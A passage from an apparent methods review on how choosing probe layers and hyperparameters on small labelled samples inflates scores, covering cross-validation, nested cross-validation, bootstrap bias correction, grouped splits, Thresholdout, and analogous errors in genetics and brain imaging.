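| All 0.70 | 200 | any layer is best | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.067 | 0 |
| All 0.70 | 1,000 | any layer is best | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.030 | 0 |
| One 0.80, the rest 0.70 | 50 | 31% | 0.846 | 0.731 | 0.115 | 0.069 |
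| One 0.80, the rest 0.70 | 200 | 85% | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| One 0.80, the rest 0.70 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These averages come from the normal approximation. With 50 examples, the flat and peaked curves produce almost the same winning score, 0.834 and 0.846, so a researcher can't tell from the winning score alone whether the layer mattered. With 200 examples, the peaked curve has almost no optimism left, while the flat one still has 0.067. Correlated errors have the same effect as more data. A correlation of 0.75 halves the noise that separates the layers, so the rows for 200 examples also approximately describe 50 examples with errors correlated at 0.75.

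Optimism falls more gradually as the true values of the settings move apart than Smith and Winkler first reported in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their 2007 correction considers three options with evenly spaced true values and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The expected optimism is 0.85 when the true values are equal and 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, where a simulation error had originally given 0.22. At that spacing, the best option is picked 73% of the time. The optimism drops to 0.07 at a spacing of three standard deviations, which for an accuracy of 0.70 on 50 examples is a gap of nearly 20 points between one setting and the next.

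Real sweeps are often closer to the flat case. When Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight configurations on the same 64 questions, the winner's true accuracy was on average 0.44 points below that of the best configuration. The winner's score overstated its true accuracy by about 3.5 points, roughly eight times that gap.

### Why measured regret is too high

Subtracting the chosen setting's test score from the highest test score in the sweep overstates regret, because chance inflates the highest score. The highest score is at least T(b), the test score of the truly best setting. Since T(b) averages μ(b), the highest score averages μ(b) or more, and the measured regret is too large on average by the difference. If all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.70, the true regret is zero, but the measured regret averages 0.13 with 50 test examples and 0.03 with 1,000.

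Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, calculated this kind of gap over 36,000 trained models. In each search, they trained a model with each of 30 random configurations. They then took the test score of the configuration that did best on test data and subtracted the test score of the one that did best on validation data, so the gap can never be negative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gap averaged 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the type of network. On MRPC, a smaller dataset for recognising paraphrases, it averaged 1.0 to 1.6 points. The gap was exactly zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches and 13% of the MRPC ones, nearly always because the same configuration did best on both validation and test data.

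They then scored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new images. The configurations picked on test data and those picked on validation data did equally well, within the noise, so choosing on the validation set had sacrificed very little performance and most of the measured gap was luck. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is often less harmful than textbooks suggest, partly because it raised all the networks' scores by similar amounts and hardly changed their ranking. But their datasets had between 2,767 and 60,000 examples, and tuning on the test set would do more harm with 50 examples.

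Average regret also has an upper limit that can be estimated without test scores for every setting. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several unbiased scores is on average at least as high as the best true value, so the average of V(w) is at least μ(b). The paper also proves that choosing on one set of data and scoring on another gives an average no higher than the best true value, so the average of T(w) is at most μ(b). Average regret therefore cannot exceed the average drop from the winner's validation score to its test score. In the peaked example with 50 examples, the average drop is 0.115 and the regret is 0.069. A single sweep gives only a noisy estimate of the average drop, which can be negative, so the limit is useful mainly to a researcher who can repeat the sweep on many different splits of the data.

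### Why a larger grid can make the choice worse

Adding settings to a sweep never lowers the true score of the best one available, but it can lower the true score of the one chosen. A researcher who tries only the layer with a true accuracy of 0.80 gets 0.80. If they add one layer with a true accuracy of 0.70 and choose between the two on 50 examples, they have a 12% chance of picking the worse layer, which lowers the expected true score to 0.79. Adding 31 such layers lowers it to 0.73. A larger sweep can also help. If a researcher starts with 31 layers at 0.70, adding the 0.80 layer raises the expected true score from 0.70 to 0.73. Whether adding settings helps depends on whether the new ones include one that is better by more than the noise.

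Cawley and Talbot demonstrated the harm on synthetic data, for which they could calculate the true error. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each dataset, adjusting its settings step by step to minimise a cross-validation error. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the search started to fit the settings to chance features of the 64 examples.

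A selection score's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance across samples. A bias that is the same for every setting doesn't affect their ranking, but high variance changes the ranking with each new sample. To isolate the variance, Cawley and Talbot fixed one training set and tuned two hyperparameters on 100 different validation sets. With 64 examples in each validation set, the chosen classifiers ranged from far too simple to badly over-fitted. With 256, the choices clustered much more tightly around the best values. Many of the choices that still missed the best values were only slightly worse, because the true error was nearly the same across a broad range of settings.

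A third experiment compared a small search space with a larger one that contained it. In the smaller space, the classifier had a single width for all input variables, and in the larger space it had a separate width for each. The best classifier in the larger space must be at least as good as the best in the smaller one. But the smaller space gave significantly lower test error on most of the 13 benchmark datasets, and the larger space was significantly better only on the dataset with the most training examples (1,300). On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the larger space improved the selection score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

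Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for the same effect in the records of seven large tuning studies. They checked whether the setting with the best validation score at the end of a search did worse on test data than one that had led earlier in the search. It did not in about 60% of searches, excluding those in which no leader had improved noticeably on the starting point. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the default or the first setting tried. That last share ranged from almost none to more than 15% across the studies.

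In one of the seven, the number of examples varied by design, and using 5,000 instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of a loss. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect shrank towards the end of the 500 settings tried. Even the smallest of those datasets was ten times the size of a typical 50-example validation set for a probe.

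## Cross-validation, nested cross-validation and the bootstrap

A researcher with 60 labelled examples can't spare many for validation or testing, so each score from a single split is noisy. Resampling methods reuse every example in different roles. They differ in what they estimate, how many probes the researcher must fit, and which score she may report as the probe's performance.

Suppose the examples are 30 true and 30 false statements, and the sweep covers 32 layers with one probe per layer and a fixed regularisation strength. The researcher runs the language model over the statements once and stores the activations, so even thousands of probe fits take little compute. For the worked figures, suppose also that the probe at every layer has a true accuracy of 0.70 whatever the training set size, and that the probes' errors are independent across layers.

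### A single hold-out split

1. Divide the statements at random into 30 for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing.
2. Fit a probe at each of the 32 layers on the training statements.
3. Score all 32 probes on the validation statements and pick the best layer.
4. Refit that layer's probe on the 45 training and validation statements, and score it once on the test statements.
5. Refit it on all 60 statements for later use.

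This takes 34 fits. The winner's validation score averages 0.92 here. Its test score averages 0.70 and is the one to report. The test score estimates the accuracy of the probe fitted on 45 statements. With only 15 test statements, its standard error is 0.12, and another random split could lead to a different layer and a very different score.

### K-fold cross-validation

1. Divide the statements into K = 5 folds of 12, with six true and six false statements in each.
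2. Set one fold aside, fit a probe at every layer on the other 48 statements, and score all the probes on that fold.
3. Repeat until each fold has been the scoring fold once.
4. Average each layer's five scores and pick the best layer.
5. Refit that layer's probe on all 60 statements.

This takes 5 × 32 + 1 = 161 fits. Each layer's score now uses all 60 statements, and the winner's score averages 0.82. That is closer to the truth than 0.92 but still 12 points too high, so the researcher should not report it. If she had fixed the layer before seeing any scores, she could report its cross-validated score.

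That score describes the fitting method more than the final probe, as Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. It comes from five other probes. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets more precisely than the error of the model fitted to the actual one. The five probes also learn from 48 statements instead of 60, which usually makes them slightly worse than the final probe. This lowers the score, while picking the highest-scoring setting raises it. Tsamardinos and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance which effect is larger, but that the score tends to be too optimistic when the sample is small and the sweep is long.

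Repeated cross-validation runs the whole procedure several times with new random folds and averages the results. Ten repeats take 1,601 fits. They reduce the noise from the division into folds, but they add no new statements, and the winner's score stays optimistic. Repeats can still improve the choice of configuration. Tsamardinos and colleagues drew small samples from nine real datasets and chose among 610 configurations. With 40 or more examples, ten repeats produced a final model at least as good as a single run's, and usually better. With 20 examples, the results varied by dataset.

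### Leave-out schemes for tiny samples

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses each statement as its own fold. Each probe trains on 59 statements, almost as many as the final probe, which makes the method attractive for tiny samples. In the example, this takes 60 × 32 + 1 = 1,921 fits. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out every possible group of p statements in turn. The 60 statements form 1,770 pairs, so p = 2 takes 1,770 × 32 + 1 = 56,641 fits.

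Leave-one-out estimates are highly variable, according to *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008), and researchers commonly use five or ten folds instead. Leave-one-out can also give a completely wrong accuracy. For example, with 30 true and 30 false statements, a probe that finds nothing useful might always predict the more common class in its training set. Leaving out a true statement leaves 29 true and 30 false ones, so the probe predicts "false" and is wrong. The reverse happens for every false statement, so the estimated accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. Folds with equal numbers of both classes avoid this.

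AUC can't be computed on a single example, so leave-one-out cross-validation on 60 examples has to pool the scores from 60 different probes and compute one AUC from them. This works only if all the probes' scores are on the same scale.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the choice of layer inside each training set, so that the statements used for the final scoring never influence the choice.

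1. Divide the statements into five outer folds of 12 and set one aside.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 48 statements for all 32 layers, and pick the best layer (128 fits).
3. Refit that layer's probe on all 48 statements and score it on the outer fold (one fit).
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.
5. To get a probe for later use, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on all 60 statements and refit the winner (161 fits).

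Steps 1 to 4 take 5 × 129 = 645 fits, and the whole procedure takes 806. In general, the procedure takes K²C + K + 1 fits for K folds and C settings. The researcher may report the average outer score, which is 0.70 in the example.

The outer score estimates how well the whole procedure, including the sweep, works with 48 statements. It doesn't estimate the performance of layer 14 or any other single layer, because the five outer folds may each pick a different one. A paper can report this score with the layer the sweep picked on all 60 statements. It should also report how often the outer folds agreed on the layer, since disagreement means the data barely determine the choice.

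According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software method for small scientific datasets, nesting removes the inflation but increases variance. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compared nested with ordinary cross-validation for choosing among 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. The two procedures led to algorithms of practically the same quality, provided the algorithms had few hyperparameters to tune. Nesting is therefore unnecessary for choosing among such algorithms, but the score of the chosen one is still biased under ordinary cross-validation.

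### The bootstrap

1. Draw 60 statements at random from the 60, putting each one back after drawing it. Some appear several times, and on average about 22 don't appear at all.
2. Fit a probe at every layer on the drawn statements and score it on the missing ones.
3. Repeat, say, 500 times, average each layer's scores and pick the best layer.
4. Refit that layer's probe on all 60 statements.

The bootstrap takes 500 × 32 + 1 = 16,001 fits. Each probe learns from only about 38 different statements, so the bootstrap tends to underestimate the performance of a layer fixed in advance. The best layer's score is still optimistic, because the layer was chosen using the same scores. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found cross-validation preferable for estimating performance. The bootstrap is more useful for resampling finished predictions, which requires no new fits.

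### Corrections that need no extra fits

Five-fold cross-validation produces a table of 60 rows and 32 columns that records whether each layer's probe classified each statement correctly. Two methods use this table to estimate how much the selected layer's cross-validated accuracy overstates its accuracy on new statements.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small copy of the whole sweep. In every fold, they compare the best layer in that fold with the overall winner:

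estimated optimism = average over folds of (best accuracy in the fold − winner's accuracy in the fold).

In the example, the best layer in each fold of 12 averages 0.94, while the overall winner averages 0.82. The difference, 0.12, is the estimated optimism, and subtracting it from the winner's accuracy gives just under 0.70. Tibshirani and Tibshirani tested the method on gene measurements from 128 tissue samples, half for training and half for testing. The lowest cross-validated error was 4.7%, the correction raised it to 7.4%, and the test error was 8%.

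Small folds make the correction too large. With ten folds of six statements, some layer almost always gets all six right, so the estimated optimism grows to 0.18 and the corrected accuracy falls to 0.64. Tibshirani and Tibshirani saw the same problem in simulations with 40 examples and 1,000 features. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the lowest cross-validated error was 0.200 and the test error was 0.251, but the corrected error was 0.297. With five folds, the corrected error was closer to the test error, at 0.281 against 0.253. Tsamardinos and colleagues discourage the method because its bias changed direction with the sample size in their tests.

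Their own method, bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, resamples the table:

1. Draw 60 rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Pick the layer that does best on the drawn rows.
3. Score that layer on the rows that were not drawn.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and average the scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

The researcher still uses the layer that scored best on the full table and reports the average from step 4. That average is 0.70 in the example, because the rows that score a layer had no part in choosing it. When some layers really are better than others, the method tends to be slightly pessimistic, since it uses only about 38 different statements to choose a layer each time.

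Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated 196 combinations of sample size, number of configurations and true accuracy. The selected configuration's cross-validated accuracy was up to 0.17 too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction gave lower accuracy estimates than nested cross-validation, by 0.013 on average and by 0.034 in the worst case, which had 20 examples. Its intervals were also wider than necessary at that sample size.

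They also tried to reduce the number of model fits by dropping configurations that looked poor after the first few folds. With 100 examples or fewer, this usually eliminated more than 95% of the configurations within about two folds and reduced the final model's performance by up to 9%. They recommend collecting at least 50 predictions per configuration before dropping any. With 60 statements in folds of 12, a researcher would reach 50 only after the last fold.

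Pooling predictions from different folds to compute AUC has the same scale problem as leave-one-out. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a variant that avoids pooling by resampling whole folds, using one score per fold and layer. This variant is crude with only five folds, because about 4% of draws include every fold and leave none for scoring.

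| Procedure | Probe fits | Average score in the example (true accuracy 0.70) | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, winner's validation score | 34 | 0.92 | No |
| Single split, test score | 34 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Five-fold cross-validation, winner's score | 161 | 0.82 | No |
| Leave-one-out, winner's score | 1,921 | 0.82 | No |
| Nested cross-validation, outer score | 806 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani correction, five folds | 161 | 0.69 | Yes, unless the folds are very small |
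| Bootstrap bias correction | 161 | 0.70 | Yes |

### Why the spread across folds understates uncertainty

Researchers often report the average of the fold scores with an error bar based on their spread. The error bar is usually too short, because any two of the five training sets share 36 of their 48 statements, and each statement that scores one probe helps to train the other four. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, write the variance of a cross-validated score on n examples, with m in each fold, as

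Var = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one example, ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. In the example, the last term is 48γ/60. If γ is 2% of σ², that term is 0.016σ², almost as large as the first term, 0.0167σ². The true variance is then nearly double the usual estimate.

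Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on the errors from a single run of k-fold cross-validation can estimate the variance of its result without bias for every kind of data. An unbiased formula would have to be a weighted sum of the average square of an error, the average product of two errors from the same fold, and the average product of two errors from different folds. The weights must add up to zero, or the unknown average error biases the estimate. But with n examples and m per fold, matching the three terms of the variance requires weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to one. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same examples.

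The error can be large with samples of the size interpretability researchers use. Bates and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 90 examples, 1,000 features and a fixed penalty. The usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their proposed remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loop estimates the width of the interval instead of choosing a setting.

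### The one-standard-error rule

If many settings score almost equally well, a researcher can choose the simplest one instead of the highest-scoring one. The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest setting that scores above the best score minus that score's standard error. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) attributes an early use to Breiman and colleagues, who applied the rule to regression trees in 1984 and reported more stable trees.

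Regularisation strengths have a natural order of simplicity, since a stronger penalty gives a simpler probe. Suppose the best of several strengths scores 0.82 on 60 statements, with a standard error of 0.05. The one-standard-error rule then picks the strongest penalty that scores at least 0.77. Layers have no such order, so a researcher who applies the rule to them must define one in advance, such as preferring the earliest layer. The selected score still shouldn't be reported as an estimate of accuracy, because in the flat example the selected layer will usually have scored at least 0.77, although its true accuracy is 0.70.

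*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) points out that using one standard error is a convention. A one-sided test at the 5% level would correspond to about 1.6. The usual standard error also ignores the correlation between settings' scores that comes from evaluating them all on the same examples. In *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics study, the original rule selected models with far too few resonances, and a modified rule that accounts for this correlation came close to the true number. For two probes whose predictions differ on 10% of the 60 statements, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 that the original rule uses.

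The rule can also simplify too much. In one simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it had the same effect as tuning on about 23% of the data. In the baseline simulation in *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026), the rule raised the score for identifying the relevant variables from 0.268 to 0.496, but also slightly increased prediction error. When the signal was weak, it lowered the score by 0.264 and selected no variables in 98% of the runs. A probe trained on a few dozen examples of a subtle behaviour may be closer to the weak-signal case.

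### Selecting less

A researcher can also reduce optimism by making fewer choices, most simply by fixing a short list of settings before seeing any scores. If she tries four layers spread through the model instead of all 32, the expected excess in the top score falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and the sweep takes 21 fits instead of 161. She may miss the best layer, but neighbouring layers usually perform similarly, so the loss is small unless performance peaks over a narrow range of layers.

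Choosing one setting for many tasks also reduces the excess. Suppose a researcher has 20 tasks with 60 examples each and picks the layer with the highest average score over all of them. The standard error of each layer's average falls from 0.059 to 0.013, and the expected excess falls to 0.03. She can remove the excess by choosing each task's layer using only the other 19 tasks. The task's own 60 examples then don't affect the choice, so she can report its cross-validated score at that layer.

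Pooling loses accuracy on tasks whose best layer differs from the shared one. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on questions where a passage contradicts what the model has learned, then applied them to a task where the model splits a biography into separate claims. Layer 20 had the best accuracy on the questions. In one comparison on the biographies, it reached an AUC of only 0.63, while layer 28 reached 0.98. Pooling is therefore safer across similar tasks.

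Yen also reported all 21 layers instead of relying on a single chosen layer, and compared each with random directions, correcting for the number of layers tested. This changed the conclusion. At layer 28, random directions had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91, and the layer passed or failed the test depending on how Yen drew them. No other layer passed.

Averaging across layers removes the need to choose one. A researcher can fit a probe at every layer, average the 32 predictions for each statement, and treat the combination as a single classifier. She can report its cross-validated score because she hasn't selected a layer. Scoring the combination takes 160 fits, and the final version takes 32 more. Averaging works well when several layers carry the information and their probes make different mistakes, but if only one layer is informative, the other 31 dilute its predictions. Averaging also doesn't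 show where in the model the information is.

### Keeping related examples together

All these procedures assume that the scoring examples are new to the probe. Suppose the 60 statements form 30 contrast pairs, each with a true and a false version of the same sentence. If the researcher assigns statements to five folds at random, each statement has an 81% chance of being scored by a probe trained on its partner.

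Paraphrases on both sides of a split make a probe's score too high. Separating a contrast pair can make it too low, because the two members have opposite labels and a probe that has memorised one gets the other wrong. Yen's first probes had this second problem. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, when pairs were split at random, and 0.56 when each pair was kept whole. Choosing a layer by the first set of scores would have meant ranking the layers partly by how much their probes memorised.

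The solution is to assign whole groups to folds, here six pairs to each fold. The same rule applies to the inner folds of nested cross-validation, and the bootstrap correction should resample whole pairs instead of single rows. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend defining a group as whatever will be new when someone uses the classifier. If the classifier will be used on new people, for example, all recordings from one person belong in the same group. They also warn that keeping groups whole can make it impossible to balance the classes perfectly.

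Probing studies define their groups in different ways. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) built its prompts from templates for eight types of scenario, such as a company or a laboratory, and held out one type at a time. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) probes relations between words and splits the data by vocabulary. If "leg" is in the training set, "legs" can't appear in the test set, and the study discards any pair with one word in each set. In one test from *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on the original answers to some questions had an AUC of 0.998 on those answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to questions they had never seen.

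### When the examples come from the wrong population

Resampling only reuses the examples the researcher has. If those examples differ systematically from the cases she cares about, every fold and bootstrap sample differs in the same way. Baygin and colleagues note that the result can be stable and still not apply to those cases, and more repeats improve only its stability.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an extreme case in which probes for honesty had AUCs of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those in training, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions. The drop occurred in all five model families tested, even when the rewording only substituted some words. Cross-validation on the original wording would have given a nearly perfect score with a tiny error bar, so detecting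 the problem required examples with different wording.

### Reusing a hold-out set safely

Cross-validation and the bootstrap do not protect a researcher who keeps changing her probe in response to its test score, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out. Their method, Thresholdout, places an algorithm between the researcher and the hold-out set:

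1. The researcher develops a probe on the training set and submits it.
2. The algorithm compares the probe's training and hold-out scores. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hold-out score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

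The researcher learns almost nothing about the hold-out set unless her probe overfits the training set, so she can't gradually adapt her probes to the hold-out set. The number of questions she may ask grows exponentially with the size of the hold-out set, but the number of overfitted probes she may submit grows at most quadratically.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reuse of a hold-out set on 10,000 training and 10,000 hold-out examples with random labels, where no classifier can be more than 50% accurate. They selected features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The ordinary hold-out estimate of its accuracy was above 63%, because they had also used the hold-out set to choose the features. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, gave a valid estimate. In a second experiment, where 20 features were related to the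 label, Thresholdout still produced a good classifier.

Thresholdout's guarantee requires far more data than a small sample provides. For 32 questions, a budget of one, an accuracy of ±0.1 and 95% confidence, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires a hold-out set of about 1.2 million examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 320 examples are enough to limit the overstatement to 0.1 for a list of 32 settings fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's values for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer examples than the proof requires, but it still used 10,000. Thresholdout therefore suits a large shared benchmark that many researchers query repeatedly. For a researcher with 60 statements, the practical options are to limit the number of choices, include all of them in nested cross-validation or the bootstrap correction, and collect new statements if she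 changes the method after seeing the result.

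## Experiments on data with no signal, from genetics and brain imaging

If a dataset has no relationship between its features and labels, no hyperparameter setting can do better than guessing, so any score above chance is optimism. Geneticists and neuroscientists ran experiments on such data long before interpretability researchers did. Their datasets were similar in shape to probing datasets, with a few dozen labelled examples and thousands of measurements per example.

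### Choosing genes before cross-validating

A gene-expression study measures how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample and trains a classifier to tell, for example, tumours from normal tissue. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two well-known datasets, one with 62 colon samples of 2,000 genes each and one with 72 leukaemia samples of 7,129 genes each. Earlier researchers had reported nearly perfect classifiers that used only two or three genes. They had chosen those genes using all the samples and only then cross-validated the classifier, so they had already used every held-out sample to choose the genes.

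With three genes chosen this way, the cross-validated error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again inside each fold, the error was about 15% on the colon data, with about eight genes, and about 5% on the leukaemia data.

They then randomly shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and chose genes afresh each time. When they chose the genes before cross-validating, the estimated error was about 10% for a classifier with eight genes and almost zero for one with 128. Choosing the genes inside the folds gave estimates of 40% to 45%. That is close to guessing, because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, and guessing "tumour" at random for the same proportion of samples would be wrong 46% of the time.

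The size of the effect depends on the number of genes. Across 62 samples, the correlation between an irrelevant gene and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The strongest correlation among 2,000 independent irrelevant genes is typically about 0.44, and much of it remains in each held-out fold because the held-out samples were also used to select the gene. A probing study would make the same mistake if it picked the 100 activations that best separate 60 statements and then cross-validated a probe on them.

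### Tuning classifiers on random numbers

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied a less obvious version of the problem, in which the experimenter tunes only one or two hyperparameters. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with two classes of 20 samples and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. For each dataset, they chose the classifier setting with the lowest cross-validation error, then measured the tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

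One classifier, shrunken centroids, moves the average of each of the two classes towards the overall average, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average. Its only hyperparameter sets how far the averages move. The setting with the lowest cross-validated error had a mean estimated error of 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. The estimate was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. The 12-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors for 40 examples, which matches the formula for the expected maximum over ten independent settings.

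The other classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes and had two hyperparameters to tune. Its winning setting had a mean estimated error of 41.7%, although the true error was again 50%. The estimate was below 30% on 22.2% of the datasets according to the paper's results table, or 38% according to its abstract. Varma and Simon used a simpler search than the published method they were imitating, and note that this may have reduced the bias.

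Nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias. It estimated an error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids on random data. In another test, where ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, it estimated an error of 35.3% for the support vector machine, against a true error of 32.0%.

Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. A smaller training set could raise the error if there were something to learn, but on random data a classifier has a 50% error rate however many samples it trains on. The 54.2% estimate more likely comes from the class imbalance that leave-one-out creates in each training set.

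### Choosing a brain region and testing it on the same data

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Neuroscientists "decode" these recordings by training a classifier to predict what a person was seeing or doing, much as a probe predicts a label from a layer's activations. They often restrict the classifier to a region of interest, a choice similar to choosing which layer to probe.

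*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the danger with brain recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The experimenters used all the recordings to select the voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers.

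When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task. The faulty analysis had therefore exaggerated the effect of object type and created a false effect of task. An interpretability researcher would make the same error by using all 60 statements to pick a layer and then dividing them into training and test halves.

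This bias also occurs in regions with real activity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain in which one region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for voxels with more activity in A than in D, then compared A with B inside it on the same data. A test at the 5% level falsely found a difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection favoured voxels in which noise had raised the response to A. Similarly, a researcher gives truth an advantage by picking the layer where a truth probe scores best and then comparing truth with another concept at that layer on the same examples.

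Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked for this practice in all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little information to judge. They do not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the biased analysis and the bias may be small.

### Error bars at typical sample sizes

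Even correct cross-validation is imprecise at the sample sizes common in brain imaging. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) surveys 642 decoding and diagnosis studies and finds a median of 89 samples. It compares cross-validated accuracies with accuracies on new data, in simulations and real recordings, and reports the range that contains 90% of the errors.

| Samples | Likely error of a cross-validated accuracy |
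|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 100 samples, sampling noise in the count of right and wrong answers would by itself give an error range of ±7 points. The range is wider for brain recordings because samples from the same person or session resemble each other, which lowers the effective sample size. These ranges also assume that the experimenter fixed the analysis in advance.

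Varoquaux used brain scans of one person looking at faces and places and inverted the labels in every second session, so that no analysis should do better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis, which differed in the classifier, the number of voxels and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Picking the best variant explains only part of the 71%, because the variants' average score also changed between subsets of sessions.

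He also found that published accuracies are often lower in studies with more samples. We would expect this if researchers publish their best scores and small studies have the noisiest ones. Larger studies also include more varied patients and scanners, which could explain some of the difference.

### What carries over to neural networks

A brain scanner gives a different reading each time a person sees the same picture, whereas a neural network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Interpretability researchers can also record every layer for as many texts as they like, and repeat the recording as often as they like.

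None of this makes a validation score from 50 labelled statements more precise, because the ±7-point uncertainty for 100 samples comes only from which examples the experimenter happened to use. The random numbers in Varma and Simon's experiment had no measurement error either.

Extra activations can make the problem worse. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a linear classifier with as many inputs as examples can always separate its training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe trained on 60 statements and a layer of 4,000 activations has about 67 inputs per example. It will therefore fit accidents of its training set unless regularisation prevents it, and researchers need held-out examples to detect this. More texts help only if somebody can label them, which is easy for spelling or parts of speech but hard for deception. The lessons from brain imaging therefore apply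 most strongly to the behaviours that safety researchers care about.

Neuroscientists who study cognition can partly compensate by repeating an experiment on many people. Repeating a sweep on several language models helps less if every model is given the same 60 statements, because an unusually easy set may be easy for all of them.

Unlike brain-imaging researchers, who can't randomly rewire a person's brain and repeat the scan, interpretability researchers can build a version of the system that lacks whatever they are looking for. They can do this in seconds by re-drawing the network's weights at random.

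### Dead salmons in interpretability

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In standard analyses, some voxels appeared to respond. The researchers had tested a very large number of voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. The paper uses "dead salmon" for a case in which a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The paper averaged the activations for 300 film reviews and tested whether any of the main directions of variation at any layer correlated with whether the reviews were positive or negative. Many did at the 5%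 level, without a correction for the number of tests. A probe on the same activations also did better than chance.

The correlations should disappear after a correction, but the probe's score has a different cause. A network with random weights transforms its input but preserves information about it, so its activations still depend on which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" indicate the review's sentiment. The probe uses real information that was already in the input and that the network did not compute, so a larger validation set would only confirm the score.

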